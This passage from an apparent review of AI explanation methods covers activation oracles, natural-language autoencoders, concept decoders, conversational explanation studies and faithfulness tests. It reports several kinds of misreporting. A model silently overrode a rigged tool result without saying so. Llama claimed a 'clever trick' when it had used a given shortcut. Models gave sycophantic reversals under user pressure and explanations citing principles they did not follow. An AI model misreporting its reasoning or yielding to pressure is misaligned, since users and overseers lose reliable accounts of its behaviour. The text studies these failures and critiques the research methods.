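Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve the oracles' training. They thought the answers to many LatentQA questions were hard to retrieve from the activations, which would teach an oracle to guess. So they had a language model split the explained model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part.

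They also took the word-prediction examples from the explained model's own reasoning instead of web pages, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, and made the inserted activations stronger. They measured the results with AObench, their own suite of tests for oracles, on which an overall score of zero means chance. The new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435.

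The hallucination score, where higher is better, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Answers also became more specific, but that score rose only from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is again chance level. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains "marginal" but consider the oracle much easier to use.

It is still unclear how much the activations add. In an early comparison, Bauer and colleagues trained another model on the same tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed similarly. They don't regard this as strong evidence, but the comparison needs a proper test. If text alone works as well, an oracle would have little advantage over a second model that reads the conversation.

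The oracle's mistakes also vary from one attempt to the next, which makes some of them easy to filter out. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten attempts agreed. Without this filter, 46.6% of answers were correct. With it, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions. For 1,000 questions, these rates would give:

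| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| Answer only when eight of ten agree | 183 | 11 | 806 |

The filter removes nearly all the wrong answers by leaving most questions unanswered, including about 283 that the oracle would have answered correctly. With a lower threshold, the system would answer more questions but make more errors. A doctor might well prefer a system that usually says it can't tell over one that is wrong half the time, but would soon stop using a system that declined four questions out of five.

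Agreement is also only indirect evidence of truth, because an error that an oracle makes every time passes the filter. In the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, an oracle that had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems kept giving 10 and 12, whatever the problem. The 94.3% figure comes from a task with one-word answers, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. Agreement is harder to judge for explanations of several sentences, which can agree on some points and differ on others.

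### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two language models together. One, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

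$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that could apply to anything would give a poor reconstruction, so the verbaliser has to include information about this particular activation.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. After this step, the models explained 30–40% of the variation between activations, and training them jointly then raised the figure to 60–80%.

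The two models might have developed a private code that only looked like English. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether a description matched something the explained model used. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and rebuilt the activation from each version. They then added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

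The method has helped answer real "why" questions. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. The researchers confirmed this by mapping which features influenced the answer, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for addition.

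Yet the descriptions contain many false statements. One, written for a passage about Korean historical records, wrongly stated that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

The training loss explains how both can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has a value of 1 for "Korean history" and 0 for "this particular source". The reconstructor might turn the accurate description "Korean historical records" into the values 0.7 and 0. Adding the source's name to the description might change the values to 0.9 and 0.2, because the name strongly suggests Korean history.

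| Description | Rebuilt values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Korean historical records" | 0.7, 0 | 0.3² + 0² = 0.09 |
| "Korean historical records, citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 |

The false description has the smaller error, so training would favour it. The reconstructor can also ignore a false detail, in which case the detail doesn't increase the error.

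The reconstructor is therefore a weak check on individual statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but individual results were noisy. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers consider these patterns when reading the descriptions and confirm important findings by other methods.

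They could measure these errors only because they could compare the claims with the passage. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way. The researchers instead varied how realistic the situation was and found that the descriptions mentioned suspicion more or less often, as expected. This supports the method in general, but it can't show whether a particular description is true.

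### Answers that pass through a few concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes individual answers easier to check by limiting the information the answering model receives. An encoder compares the explained model's activations with 32,768 concepts learned in training and passes on only the 16 most active at each token. A decoder then answers the user's question from these concepts, without access to the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

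Most of the training uses ordinary text. The encoder reads activations from the middle of a passage, and the decoder must predict the words that come next. The researchers then train the decoder on questions about what the explained model assumes about its user. A separate automated process labels each concept by looking for text in which it is active. A user who doubts an answer can look up the concepts behind it.

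In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 50 harmful requests, usually giving the user's safety as its reason. The decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of the cases. In 48 of the 50, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal or formal contexts.

This suggests that the decoder didn't invent the legal theme, but it doesn't show that fear of liability caused the refusals. A request for bomb-making instructions may activate legal concepts simply because making bombs is illegal. The label also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too. Huang and colleagues agree that it is hard to test directly why a model refused.

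The evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake the same model often makes, claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had intervened on the model and found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, so we know the dates helped cause it.

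Restricting the decoder to a few concepts can also discard information it needs. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers that it couldn't work out, and included the answer in the message as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama usually claimed to have used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely than Llama to mention the shortcut. It did best without the limit on concepts, but then its answer could no longer be traced. Text inversion may have helped here too, since the activations given to the decoder came from the message that contained the shortcut.

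Even when an answer can be traced to specific concepts, those concepts may be hard to interpret. In one example, a hidden note implied that the user was male, and the researchers asked the decoder which gender the assistant assumed. The relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can guess why these would point to a man, but would need to examine how the concepts behave in other conversations to check the guess.

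## Follow-up questions and what users come to believe

Users of any explanation system will often ask follow-up questions. Over several answers, they build up a picture of the model that can be wrong even if each answer was true.

### What an answer can leave out

People rarely list every cause when they explain something to each other. In a 2019 review of social science research on explanation, Tim Miller found that people expect one or two causes, chosen to fit the alternative they have in mind, as in the indigo bunting example. A natural answer about a model with dozens of features must therefore leave out most of what influenced the output.

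Some omissions are harmless. Suppose a bank's model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's debts, and eight other features each shifted her score slightly, but their effects nearly cancelled out. The explanation "The model rejected your application because of your debts" leaves out all eight, but she will still correctly expect the model to approve the loan if she pays off the debts and applies again.

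Now suppose the model refuses anyone who has large debts or has spent less than two years in their job, and both apply to her. Her debts were enough for a refusal, but the same sentence now misleads her, because she could spend six months paying them off and be refused again. The system could have caught this by removing the debts from her record and rerunning the model. The model would still have refused her, which would have shown that the answer needed to include another reason.

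The comparison a user has in mind also affects what an answer can leave out. If the doctor in the pneumonia case asks why a nineteen-year-old with asthma got a lower estimate than an eighty-year-old with asthma, the answer can safely leave asthma out, because both patients have it. If she asks why the estimate is low at all, leaving asthma out hides what she most needs to know.

Omissions are less risky in conversation because users can ask for more, but they need a reason to ask. For example, an applicant who is told only about her debts has no reason to ask about her job.

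### Leading questions

A follow-up answer should agree with the earlier answers and with the model. If an earlier answer was wrong, the follow-up can't agree with both, and the system should correct itself openly. Language models often agree with the user instead, which is called sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to abandon a correct output for one the user seems to prefer.

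Suppose a doctor asks why the estimated risk is high for the diabetes patient from the earlier example, whose glucose and BMI raised the estimate and whose age lowered it slightly. The system replies that her glucose raised it most and her BMI raised it a little. "So it was her age?" asks the doctor. "Yes, at 52 her age is an important factor," the system replies. The doctor points out that it had named glucose before. "You're right," it answers. "Her glucose and her age both raised the estimate."

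The last reply fits everything in the conversation but is false. The first reply was accurate, but it left out age, so the doctor was free to guess about its effect. A system that checked the stored scores before each reply would have answered, "No, her age lowered the estimate slightly. The main reason was her glucose."

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a test of this kind of assent on factual questions. The researchers used only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, even with the options swapped, and counted how many answers changed when a user stated a wrong opinion. All three models tested changed a larger share of their answers over several rounds of conversation than in a single round.

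A model that gives in to a user may also supply a reason, which makes it harder to recognise that the model is merely agreeing. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines 101 responses in which a reasoning model with eight billion parameters gave an incorrect answer under pressure from the user, and identifies 1,462 sentences that tipped the model towards agreement. Of these, 41% were plausible but incorrect reasoning. In another 22%, the model treated the user's suggestion as something its answer had to fit.

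These experiments tested answers to exam-style questions. A limited search found no study that measured how often a system changes its explanation of a model when a user pushes it over several turns. The problem could well be worse for explanations, because the reasons for one patient's estimate are only in the scores, whereas a language model may have learned the answer to an exam question in training.

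Earlier mistakes may also make later ones more likely, because the system's own replies remain in the conversation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. Adding an argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by 0.82 to 1.03 points on average. The models rated each answer separately, outside a conversation, but the result suggests that a mistaken explanation could influence later replies. It is therefore safer to answer each follow-up from the stored scores than from the earlier text.

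### What users gain from conversation

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested whether conversation helps people understand explanations of image classifiers. The 120 participants saw explanations from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered most. Half then spent about 15 minutes chatting with a human expert they believed was an AI system. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanation alone.

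Before and after this, participants chose the best of three classifiers. All three gave identical predictions on the five test images, so participants could use only the explanations to tell which was best. They also rated their trust in the explanation method from 1 to 7.

| | Conversation, before and after | Reading alone, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
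| Correct choices, Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| Trust, LIME | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Trust, Grad-CAM | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

People clearly learned something from the conversations, but they were talking with a human expert, so the results don't show what current software can achieve. Many of the participants' 397 questions were about the basics of machine learning and explanation methods, so some of the gain probably came from having a teacher. Trust rose by almost the same amount for both methods, even though people using LIME still chose the wrong classifier nearly half the time.

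Zhang and colleagues also picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so in their test a sensible explanation was a reliable sign of a better classifier. We therefore can't tell whether conversation would help people recognize a bad model when its explanation is sensible.

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could predict a model's output. The model used a person's details to estimate whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other got the same kinds of explanation in a chat window by clicking prepared questions. Both groups then predicted, without help, the model's output for people they had seen at the start.

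The chat group predicted the model's behavior significantly better (p = 0.004), although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt they understood it or in their confidence. The people who improved most asked more questions and typically found out which features mattered most before looking at what would happen if a single feature changed.

The result is encouraging because scripted answers leave little room for errors in wording. But the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. Some were excluded because they justified a choice in the final test with a feature that the researchers had made irrelevant. They had misunderstood the model, so removing them could have affected the comparison if one format produced more such mistakes than the other.

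*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured decisions instead. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their decisions. The model was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, and the others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chat systems. Two of the chat systems were scripted, and one of those steered people towards the features behind their own first decision. The third used GPT-4.

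| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steering chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when the advice was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their decision when they were right and the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
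| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how many correct decisions they made, and every group did worse than the model alone. People who used the GPT-4 chat spent the most time and were the least likely to stick to a correct decision, significantly less likely than people with the dashboard. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up without registering it in advance. The model was wrong in only about three of the ten cases, so each person had few chances to resist bad advice.

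They write in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but their tests found no significant gain over the dashboard. The GPT-4 group even did worse on one measure, which compared the features people considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking. This is a loose measure of understanding, though, because someone could understand the model perfectly and have good reasons to weigh the features differently.

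The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. People can predict a model's output without knowing when it is wrong. Someone who knows that a model favors high incomes can predict its next output, but may still follow it when it approves a high earner who will default. A faithful explanation helps users decide only if it reveals something they know to be a mistake, as it would for a doctor who learns that the model lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because of asthma. Most people judging loans for an online study don't know enough to spot such mistakes.

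Most participants preferred SimXAI to the older system it replaced, but that doesn't show they understood the model. The chat group in Mindlin's study learned more but didn't feel that they had. In the loan study, people who felt they understood the model better tended to rely on it too much. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do.

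### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Several studies suggest that explanations of a model's wrong answers often look right, which makes relying too much on the model more dangerous.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told language models to argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing these answers were before and after reading the arguments, with a score of 1, 3 or 5. GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating by 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's raised it by 0.06 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.10. However, the average ratings before any argument ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three models, when they should have been similar. The differences between the groups of raters were larger than any of the effects, which makes it hard to compare the models.

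Ajwani and colleagues also used a language model to look for persuasion techniques in the arguments. It labeled 79% of GPT-4's arguments as using evidence selectively. Any natural explanation is selective, so users can't treat selectivity as a warning sign.

Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings from people, as well as ratings from language models. An argument for a wrong answer raised people's ratings of that answer by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on another. An argument for the right answer lowered its ratings by 0.26 and 0.44. They suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is so obvious. One-sided arguments therefore made right and wrong answers look more alike, even on questions that people can usually answer for themselves.

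In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants rated their trust in an AI's answers from 1 to 7. In about two thirds of cases, they said their trust depended mainly on the explanation, and they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones (an average of 4.53 versus 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant). When they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

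Herrewijnen and colleagues cite these three studies as evidence about self-explanations, but the researchers who ran them had told the language models which answers to defend. The studies show that a fluent argument can make a wrong answer convincing, but not how people respond when a model accurately describes how it reached a wrong answer.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) came closer by using a model's own answers and reasoning. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each type of explanation, to judge answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the other published figures.

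| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Of the explanations tested, only arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but the six-point drop amounts to only about six judgements, because each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw both sides (40.9%). These figures don't support their conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust.

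Showing both sides can also make people doubt right answers. In the common-sense study by Palta and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer lowered their ratings of right answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points on the two sets of questions, while their ratings of wrong answers barely changed. They usually knew the answer already, and the arguments gave them reasons to doubt it. The exam problems were too hard for most participants, so they had little knowledge for the arguments to undermine. An explanation system might therefore do better to show arguments against an answer mainly when users can't judge the answer themselves.

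None of these studies compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues that did. Users who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses as much when the explanations were unfaithful as when they were faithful.

### Saying "I cannot tell"

If users can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, the system has to indicate how far to trust each explanation, which many practitioners have asked for. Sometimes it should reply "I cannot tell," but most systems lack several kinds of information they need to do so at the right times.

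A system that answers follow-up questions has to identify which ones it can answer from the model. Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia case asks whether the low estimate assumes the patient will get prompt treatment. A system with a list of the model's features could find that none of them covers treatment and decline to answer, if its designers allowed that.

The system also needs to estimate the error in its computed explanation. Suppose it estimates SHAP values ten times from different random samples. The value for glucose is between +0.19 and +0.23 every time, but the value for age varies from −0.04 to +0.03. An honest answer would decline only the uncertain part of the question: "Her glucose raised the estimate most. Her age made little difference, and I can't tell whether it raised or lowered the estimate."

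Stable results can still be wrong, as the agreement filter for activation oracles showed. To turn stability into a stated confidence, designers need a set of cases with known answers. If explanations with a given amount of variation were right in 90 of 100 such cases, the system can reasonably report about 90% confidence in similar cases. The wording also needs care, because users could easily confuse "I'm 90% sure that glucose mattered most" with "Her risk is 59%".

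A self-explanation has no scores to vary, so the simplest approach is to ask the language model how sure it is. But Palod and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues in which models were often overconfident, particularly on tasks that needed specialised knowledge. Language models also tend not to decline questions. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models answered even though the input lacked the necessary information.

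Stating a confidence level may not improve users' decisions either. In an earlier study that Palod and colleagues describe, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people still couldn't tell which predictions at the same confidence level were wrong. Palod and colleagues also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies. A system whose explanation methods disagree might therefore help users more by showing the disagreement than by giving a percentage.

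Users may rate "I cannot tell" lower than a confident answer. A limited search found no study that tested this directly, but He and colleagues warn that trust may fall when a system can't answer people's questions. Users who rate the reply right away know that they got no answer, but not that they may have avoided a false one. Immediate ratings can also fail to reflect what helps people learn. In Mindlin and colleagues' study, the people who improved most made the most use of explanations that changed one feature at a time, yet rated these the least useful.

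Low ratings would matter most if developers trained the system on them, because it would learn to answer when it should decline. Designers could reduce the problem by having the system offer something it can compute instead. For the question about treatment, it could reply, "I can't tell, because the model has no information about treatment. I can show you how much her asthma lowered the estimate." The doctor still wouldn't know what the model would predict for an untreated patient, but she would know why the system couldn't tell her and have a reason to be careful with the low estimate.

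## Testing whether an answer is faithful

A system can state how far to trust its explanations only if someone has measured how often they are true. Measuring this directly requires comparing each explanation with the correct one, which nobody has for most models. Researchers can score response-to-tool faithfulness without it, but only by treating the tool's output as correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, and that answer keys written by people can't test faithfulness either. Suppose doctors mark the facts in each record that justify a diagnosis, and a model's explanations are scored by how closely they match. When the model is wrong, or right for a bad reason, a faithful explanation shouldn't match. No doctor would mark asthma as a reason for a low risk of dying of pneumonia, so a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would lose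 points for its most important statement.

Researchers therefore test what should follow if an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

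They left open whether these assumptions hold, and the loan model described earlier breaks the assumption of independence, because losing the income matters only if the collateral is lost too. The tests also expose a bad method more easily than they confirm a good one, because a single failed case shows that a method isn't always faithful, while proving that it is would mean checking a huge number of inputs.

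### Deleting what the explanation names

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. A tester can also keep only those features, and the output should then stay the same. TalkToModel's fidelity score is a milder version that perturbs features instead of removing them.

Testing an explanation by deleting a feature is difficult because a model usually needs a value for every feature, so the tester has to replace the deleted value with another. If an explanation names glucose as the main reason, the tester might set glucose to zero. No living patient has a glucose of zero, and the classifier was not trained on any such record. Its output may change sharply because the record is unusual, whether or not glucose was the reason for the original prediction.

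*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A standard image classifier labelled 76.68% of photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with an average colour. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the damaged photographs, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen anything like them. A tester who deleted the pixels an explanation marked as important could therefore have seen a large drop in accuracy even if the pixels had been chosen at random.

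Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Run an explanation method on every image and rank the pixels by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in the training and test images.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of models trained after random deletion.

If the method has found the important pixels, models trained without those pixels should do worse than models trained after random deletion. The basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random deletion. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better, but SmoothGrad, which averages 15 such estimates, did worse than a single estimate.

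ROAR takes a lot of compute. The experiments used 540 altered datasets with five training runs on each, or 2,700 runs in all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers it one of the more defensible tests but notes that researchers have applied it only at small scale. Retraining a large language model for every test would be infeasible.

The retrained model is also different from the one the user asked about. Suppose a diabetes classifier uses glucose and ignores a second blood test that contains the same information. An explanation that names glucose is true. But if a tester deletes glucose and retrains, the new classifier will use the other test, accuracy will hardly fall, and the true explanation will look false. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and delete features in stages, so that a sharp drop in accuracy shows when the last of a set of redundant features has been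 removed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR to text and deals with redundancy by repeatedly masking words and retraining.

Deletion scores also depend heavily on details of the test. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a method can score well when testers delete the most important features first and badly when they start with the least important. Rankings of methods also change with the model, the dataset and the length of training. Users therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that a method "scored highest for faithfulness" unless the developer also describes the test.

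### Predicting the model's other answers

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. Predicting the output being explained is too easy, because the explanation often reveals it, as the written rationales did in the InterroLang study. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore tested *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on other inputs.

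In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. An explanation can mislead even if it states nothing false. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. This is reasonable, but when the researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered "no".

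For each explanation, a language model writes a set of related questions. People then read the explanation and infer the explained model's answer to each question, or mark that the explanation doesn't settle it. *Precision* is the share of these inferences that are correct:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=o_{x'}\bigr]$$

$C^*$ is the set of questions the explanation settles, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's real answer. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. A model could raise its precision by giving very narrow explanations, such as "eagles can fly", so Chen and colleagues also measured *generality*, which is higher when an explanation settles a more varied set of questions.

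On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Reasoning written before the answer had no higher precision than an explanation written afterwards. As a check on the test, making a model defend an answer it had rejected lowered precision from 83.4% to 38.2%.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, but plausibility and precision correlated at only 0.012. This is some of the most direct evidence that users can't pick out the more informative explanations by reading them, so training a model on people's approval of its explanations probably won't make the explanations more faithful.

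Precision has two weaknesses as a measure. A reader who knows the model's original answer can often guess its next one without any explanation, so the explanation may contribute little to a high score. The reader may also have to guess what the model knows. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from this work, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader needs to know how much the model thinks the bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention.

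### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues tried to correct both weaknesses by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation, on inputs close to the original. Their test has four steps:

1. The explained model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another record that differs in one or two features.
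3. A second model, the predictor, guesses the explained model's answer for the new record, once without the explanation and once with it. Both times it sees the original record and answer.
4. The explained model answers for the new record, and the researchers score both guesses.

*Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

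If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the NSG is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. A rise from 60% to 65% is also five points, but gives only 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means the predictor did better without it. The measure becomes unstable when the predictor is already nearly perfect, since a rise from 98% to 99% gives 0.5.

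In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets were tables on topics such as diabetes, income and bank marketing, with each row turned into a short description. The seventh contained traffic dilemmas. Every question had two possible answers. They averaged the results over five predictors.

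Explanations helped for all 18 models, with NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, they raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The best explanations removed about a third of the errors, but the predictors were still wrong nearly one time in five. NSG also varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

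The commercial models' explanations helped predictors more when the models reported high confidence in their answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 2.9 when it reported low confidence. The smaller open models didn't show this pattern. Across all the models, high confidence didn't mean that the answer was more likely to be right.

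### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

A gain could also come from any sensible explanation, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Explained models | Own explanation | Explanation by an outside model | Difference in points |
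|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than an outside model's in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some self-knowledge. But outside explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the model having special knowledge of itself.

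The large shared part may mean that models from different companies weigh age or education similarly, so one can describe another's reasons fairly well. Some of it probably also comes from predictors expecting changes too often. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. Seeing the explanation cut this to 12% to 20%. An explanation that only made the original answer sound settled might have had some of the same effect.

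NSG also depends on the choice of predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about five points and that of the other three by 11 or 12, so NSGs from studies that used different predictors can't be compared directly.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations fit this description, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The label may be too strong for some of these explanations, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

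One of these cases is the traffic dilemma in which GPT-5.2 stopped following its stated principle once the researchers swapped the men and women. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also stopped following it after the swap.

Each model answered each version only once, so it is hard to say what decided the answers. The sex of the victims may have affected the decision, or the model may have chosen almost at random. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked a case "arbitrarily". An explanation that cites a firm principle is unfaithful either way, but only repeated runs could show whether the model was treating men and women differently.

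In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive and didn't mention race or marital status, yet it predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job earned less. Such omissions would worry anyone using a model to judge applicants. But they don't seem to be the main pattern. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation was changed, but not when race, sex or age was.

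### Comparing computed explanations with self-explanations

A prediction test can score any explanation in words, so it can compare self-explanations with attributions put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made this comparison with three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, using their own words. A predictor then guessed each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of guesses that exactly matched the model's answer.

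| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in percentage points, across three models |
|---|---|
| Template naming the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template naming the most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

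The reworded attributions read more fluently than the templates but were far less useful than the one template that quoted a whole sentence. The language model had to write one concise sentence, so it may have cut details that the predictor needed. Designers who replace templates to make answers more natural should check whether the rewording loses such details.

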